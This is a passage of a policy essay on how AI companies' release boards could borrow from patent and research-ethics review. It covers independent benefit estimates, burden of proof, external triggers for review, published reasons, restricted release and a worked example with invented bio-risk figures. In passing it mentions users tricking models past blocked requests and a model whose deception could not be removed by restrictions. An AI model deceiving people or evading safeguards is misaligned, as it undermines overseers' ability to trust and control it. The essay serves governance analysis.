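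This applies even under a rule like OpenAI's, which leaves out benefits, because an unwritten estimate of them can still affect the decision and is harder to check. The main objection is that the product team knows the model best, and an outsider might only be guessing.

Research ethics committees have weighed risks against benefits for decades. *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (Jordan, 2019) explains that American committees for research on people must find the risks "reasonable in relation to anticipated benefits". At least one member must have no connection with the institution, and members with a conflict of interest may not take part. Researchers still describe the expected benefits themselves, and the committee judges the description.

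A company could divide the work in the same way. The product team would submit evidence for the benefits it claims, and someone whose pay does not depend on the launch would test those claims. The reviewer should count only the benefits the new model adds to those of models already on sale, as the EPO did when it compared the rabbit-skin painkiller with other drugs. Under a related rule in the EU code, the executive who monitors risk should not also run research or product development. This lesson carries over because extending the separation to benefits would take little extra effort.

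### Match the burden of proof to the harm

The EPO could reasonably require Greenpeace to provide strong proof of harm because a regulator would still check the crop. AI release boards mostly lack such a regulator, so they have little reason to require the same level of proof.

The opposite rule, which the Polish office applied to a transgenic mammal, would require the company to prove that nothing could go wrong. No developer could prove that about a general-purpose model. A company that followed the rule would have to keep even a weak chatbot off the market, and its customers would turn to less careful competitors.

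The burden could instead depend on how bad the harm would be and whether the company could stop it by withdrawing the model:

| | Company can withdraw the model | Company cannot withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Limited harm | Critics show that harm is likely | Critics show a plausible route to harm, and the company answers |
| Mass deaths or comparable harm | Critics show a plausible route to harm, and the company answers | Company shows before release that it has dealt with every plausible route |

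Someone still has to decide which row a model belongs in, and people who disagree about its risk will disagree about that too. The column is easier to choose because it depends mainly on whether the company will publish the parameters. Even a model that the company can withdraw needs testing before release, because withdrawal does not undo harm already done. Of the six lessons, this one requires the biggest departure from what the EPO did, and boards need it most because no regulator will correct a mistake before the public gets the model.

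### Let someone outside the board start a review

Norway's ethics committee received only one case because the patent office decided when to consult it. A company that lets its release board decide when to consult ethicists can expect similarly few referrals.

Stanford University tried a compulsory review, described in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021). A large AI funding programme at the university withheld grants until researchers had completed a review by a panel from fields including computer science, philosophy and medicine. In the first year the panel considered 41 proposals and asked for further discussion of all the large ones and 29% of the small ones. It rarely rejects a project. Of the researchers who answered a survey, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through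 it again. These self-reports don't measure harm avoided, but they suggest that compulsory review need not antagonise the people under review.

A commercial launch has tighter deadlines than a patent grant, and a critic with the power to start reviews might use it just to cause delay. This is less of a problem for an AI company than for a patent office, because the company releases perhaps a dozen important models a year and could review every one without waiting for a referral. For smaller updates, it could let employees or an independent trustee request a review. Under the AI Act, as Christoph notes, an alert from a panel of independent scientists can similarly lead the AI Office to evaluate a model.

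The lesson applies to AI release boards almost unchanged. But a review that somebody else can start is of limited use if the chief executive can ignore the result without explaining why.

### Publish reasons and let outsiders challenge them

Opponents of the oncomouse patent could challenge the examiners' reasoning because the EPO had published it. The American export order came without published reasons. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog describes it as a "secret letter issued without warning". The official in charge of export controls later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed it and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). The order may have been justified, but outsiders had little basis for judging it.

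Companies have serious reasons not to copy patent opposition. Publishing a full account of a model's weaknesses could help attackers, and the procedure is far too slow for AI releases. The oncomouse case lasted nineteen years, whereas OpenAI planned to replace GPT-6 Astra within weeks.

Publishing reasons is the easier lesson to apply. Under the EU code, companies must justify their decision to the AI Office and name the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The second requirement improves on patent decisions because critics can see what evidence would matter. However, the public gets only a summary, and only where necessary. Companies could publish both the justification and the conditions after removing details useful to attackers. California's law already requires them to describe what they have removed and why, as far as security allows.

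Independent testing gives outsiders a faster way to challenge a release than formal opposition. The code requires companies to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models after release, unless a model is about as safe as one that has already passed. Companies may not retaliate against the evaluators and can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days. That six-week delay is still long for a model that may soon be obsolete, and the company sets the criteria for choosing evaluators. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report showed that a critic with access can find weaknesses that ordinary readers would miss. Boards should therefore publish their reasons but replace formal opposition with testing by outsiders, some of it before release.

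### Prefer restricted release to yes or no

Harvard kept its patent by narrowing it to mice. AI companies have more ways to compromise. They can limit a model to vetted users, block some requests, or widen access gradually as they learn how people use it. The EU code lists all of these as possible safeguards.

The US government did this with Mythos 5. According to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), about 100 organisations, including operators of critical infrastructure, regained access first. Wider access followed within days, after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks.

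However, a restriction on a model is less reliable than the wording of a patent claim. A claim to mice cannot expand to cover rats, but a user may trick a model into answering a blocked request. Limiting a few features also cannot fix a fault that affects everything a model does. OpenAI could restrict GPT-6 Astra's hacking tools, but it could not have removed deception from GPT-6.1 Astra this way. The rabbit-skin painkiller had the same problem, because no version of it was harmless.

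A board that can always restrict a model also risks never refusing one. Restricted release is the right first option when the company keeps control of the model and the worry is misuse by some users. If the worry is the model's own behaviour, the board should be ready to refuse release.

### One release decision under three rules

The choice of rule can decide the outcome even when everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose a company has trained a model that speeds up medical research but could also help someone plan a biological attack that would kill 10,000 people. The company could publish the parameters, offer everyone access with filters, or limit access to vetted laboratories. The figures below are invented and cover one year.

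| | Published parameters | Public access with filters | Vetted laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an attack | 1 in 200 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Average deaths expected | 50 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Lives saved, product team's estimate | 60 | 40 | 30 |
| Lives saved, outside estimate | 12 | 8 | 6 |
| Balancing test, product team's estimate | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Balancing test, outside estimate | Refuse | Refuse | Allow |
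| Proof that harm is likely | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Categorical bar | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

The result of the balancing test depends on who estimated the benefits. With the product team's figures, even publishing the parameters passes, because it would save 60 lives and lead to 50 deaths. But filtered public access would save a net 30 lives, compared with 10 for publication, so a board that asked only whether benefits exceeded harms could approve the worst of the three options. The board should compare the options with one another.

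The proof-of-harm rule allows everything, because an attack is unlikely in each case. Publishing the parameters would carry only about a 5% chance of an attack, even over ten years. The size of the disaster makes no difference under this rule.

The categorical bar in this example forbids giving outsiders any model that lets more than 30% of untrained people pass a test of dangerous biological skills. With this model, 34% passed, so the company must refuse all three options, including the laboratory release that would save lives on either estimate. If 29% had passed, the bar would have permitted all three.

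The balancing test looks the most sensible here, but only because the example supplies the probabilities. No real board could distinguish a 1 in 20,000 chance from a 1 in 2,000 chance with much confidence. Laboratory access would be justified even if the estimates were badly wrong, since the risk would have to be twelve times the outside estimate to cancel the benefit. Public access has much less margin for error, because a fourfold error in the product team's figures would cancel the benefit, and on the outside figures the harm is already greater.

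A board that followed the six lessons would probably apply its fixed bar to publishing the parameters, which it could never reverse. It would then give access to the laboratories first and widen it if better filters reduced the risk. Halving the chance of an attack under public access would reduce expected deaths to five, below the outside estimate of eight lives saved.

### Should boards judge technical risk only?

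Some people would reject most of these lessons because they reject the comparison with patent review. They think a release board should find out what a model can do and whether its safeguards work, and leave ethics to others.

There is a good case that AI release boards should not refuse models on moral grounds. Patent examiners apply a moral rule that governments have agreed on, whereas nobody elected the staff of an AI company. If they refused models on moral grounds, a few firms would be imposing their values on hundreds of millions of users. The US Supreme Court declined to weigh the dangers of genetic research in *Chakrabarty* for a similar reason, and judges have more public authority than a company's safety team. The patent record is also thin evidence, because patent offices have refused few applications on moral grounds and little was at stake when they got one wrong. Research committees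 may be a closer model, since they can stop a project.

Research ethics committees offer a precedent for giving release boards a narrow remit. Under American rules, these committees "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained" in a study, as Bernstein and colleagues point out. A committee that tried to predict every social effect of a discovery might neglect the study's participants. Similarly, a release board that debated chatbots' effects on schools and politics might have less time to check whether a model could help build a weapon.

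This is a strong argument for limiting the subjects a board considers, but it does not make the remaining decisions technical. Tests can show that a model helps 34% of novices pass, but somebody has to set the limit at 30% by deciding how much danger to other people is acceptable for the sake of a useful product. European legislators made that kind of choice for embryos, so examiners could stick to technical questions. Legislators writing AI laws have mostly left it to the companies. California's law, for instance, requires developers to describe their own thresholds for catastrophic risk and does not set any.

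The narrow remit also leaves some harms unreviewed. The Stanford panel exists because research committees were declining to review AI projects that might harm society but did not experiment on people. A company that confines its release board to severe harms should therefore give the other questions to a separate group that has its own right to see test results. The board should say openly which of its conclusions come from tests and which are judgements about acceptable risk, so that legislators can replace those judgements with their own.
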